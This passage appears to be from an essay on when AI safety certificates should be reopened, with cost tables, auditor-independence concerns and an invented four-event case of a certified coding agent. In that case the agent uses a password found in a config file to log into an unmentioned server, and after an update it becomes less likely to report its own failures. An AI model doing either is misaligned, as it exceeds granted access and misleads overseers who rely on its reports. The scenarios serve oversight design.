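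The next example uses invented numbers to compare three trigger rules. A developer's products go through 100 notable events a year, five of which invalidate a certificate. A sensitive trigger catches 90 per cent of those five but also fires on 20 per cent of the harmless events. A strict trigger catches 60 per cent and fires on only 2 per cent of the harmless events. The third option adds a quick check, costing $100,000, after each alarm from the sensitive trigger. The check sends 95 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the false alarms to full reassessment.

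| Rule | Full reassessments a year | Failures missed | Cost of testing and delay | Harm from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 23.5 | 0.5 | $47 million | $25 million | $72 million |
| Strict trigger | 4.9 | 2.0 | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Sensitive trigger with quick check | 6.2 | 0.7 | $15 million | $36 million | $51 million |

Four out of five alarms from the sensitive trigger are false, but on its own it still costs less overall than the strict trigger unless a missed failure does less than about $25 million in damage. The quick check does better than either trigger at both $50 million and $10 million per missed failure.

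This is also the best answer to the shortage of assessors. If a full reassessment takes a team six weeks, the sensitive trigger alone requires about 141 team-weeks a year. The quick check reduces that to 37, plus the time the checks take. Guidelines that Jefferson Public Radio describes call for teams with expertise in fields from cybersecurity to privacy and mental health, but an examiner who knows which premise is in doubt can bring in one kind of specialist instead of all of them.

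The formula is much less useful for catastrophic risks. If H is $100 billion and C is still $2 million, the threshold is 1 in 50,000, and nobody can estimate p that precisely. For these risks, a fixed list of events that always reopen the certificate works better.

### Developers who avoid bad news, and auditors who need clients

The calculation also shows why the developer shouldn't apply the rule alone. If it would bear only a tenth of the $50 million harm, with customers and strangers bearing the rest, its own H is $5 million, and reassessment is worth the cost to it only when p exceeds 40 per cent. An event with a 20 per cent chance of invalidating the certificate would therefore justify reassessment for society but not for the developer.

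A developer can also keep p low by not looking for faults. Scheduled tests make this harder, and the examiner can treat missing logs or refused access as grounds for suspension. A developer that reports a fault promptly could keep its certificate during the reassessment, while one that conceals the same fault would lose it. Protecting employees who speak up is just as important. *Certified Safe* describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee told regulators about the software in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions.

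Auditors have a similar problem if they depend on the companies they examine. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the market for bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund evaluators, an idea Anthropic also supports.

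Pooled payment would remove the most direct pressure, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who fears losing access, because the developer would still control who gets access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control. A model's certificate could guarantee that access for as long as the certificate is valid. A third party should also choose the examiner after a serious trigger, since the original auditor may be reluctant to find fault with its own work.

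### One model, four events

The coding agent example shows how these responses fit together. Suppose an auditor certifies the agent in March as a hosted service for identified customers, based on the four premises about capability, propensity, safeguards and users. The deadlines below are suggestions, and the incidents are invented.

| Event | Premise affected | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
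| April: someone publishes a scaffold that lets a similar model complete a network attack | Capability, then safeguards | Try the scaffold on the agent; if it works, limit network tools to vetted customers and reassess | First result in 5 working days, reassessment in 30 days |
| June: on a routine job, the agent logs into a server that nobody mentioned | Propensity | Cut outside connections, preserve the logs and suspend the certificate for unattended work | Restriction and notice to the auditor within 24 hours, decision in 45 days |
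| September: the developer fine-tunes the agent to close a newly discovered way around its refusals | Safeguards, possibly propensity | Run a short test, release the fix, then repeat a sample of the original tests | Short test in 2 days, sample within 14 days of release |
| December: the developer proposes to publish the weights | Users and safeguards | Carry out a new assessment that includes modified versions | Before publication |

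In April, the developer runs the scaffold ten times and the agent completes the attack in three of the runs. The capability premise no longer holds, so the auditor spends most of the 30 days on the filters and customer checks, which it had examined only briefly in March. It then recertifies the agent on the condition that only vetted security firms can use its network tools.

The June incident starts with one customer's complaint. The logs show that the agent found a password in a configuration file and used it to finish its job. The developer can't reproduce this in twenty attempts, but the restriction stays because the behaviour is severe and the assessment had excluded it. Customers can use the agent only if a person approves each outside connection. The auditor lifts the suspension only after running its own tests of a new permission system. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for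 reporting serious cybersecurity breaches may also apply.

Speed matters most in September, because attackers are already using the flaw. The two-day test shows that the fix works and that refusals of other dangerous requests are unchanged, so the developer releases the fix. The larger sample then shows that the agent has become less likely to report when it has failed a task. That isn't dangerous enough to justify restoring the flaw, so the developer keeps the fix, warns customers and corrects the new fault in the next update, which goes through the same tests.

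The auditor can refuse the December request within days, without spending months on modified versions, unless the developer has new evidence that the published model couldn't carry out the attack. The auditor already knows from April that the agent can complete an attack, and that the certificate depends on filters and customer checks, which publication would remove.
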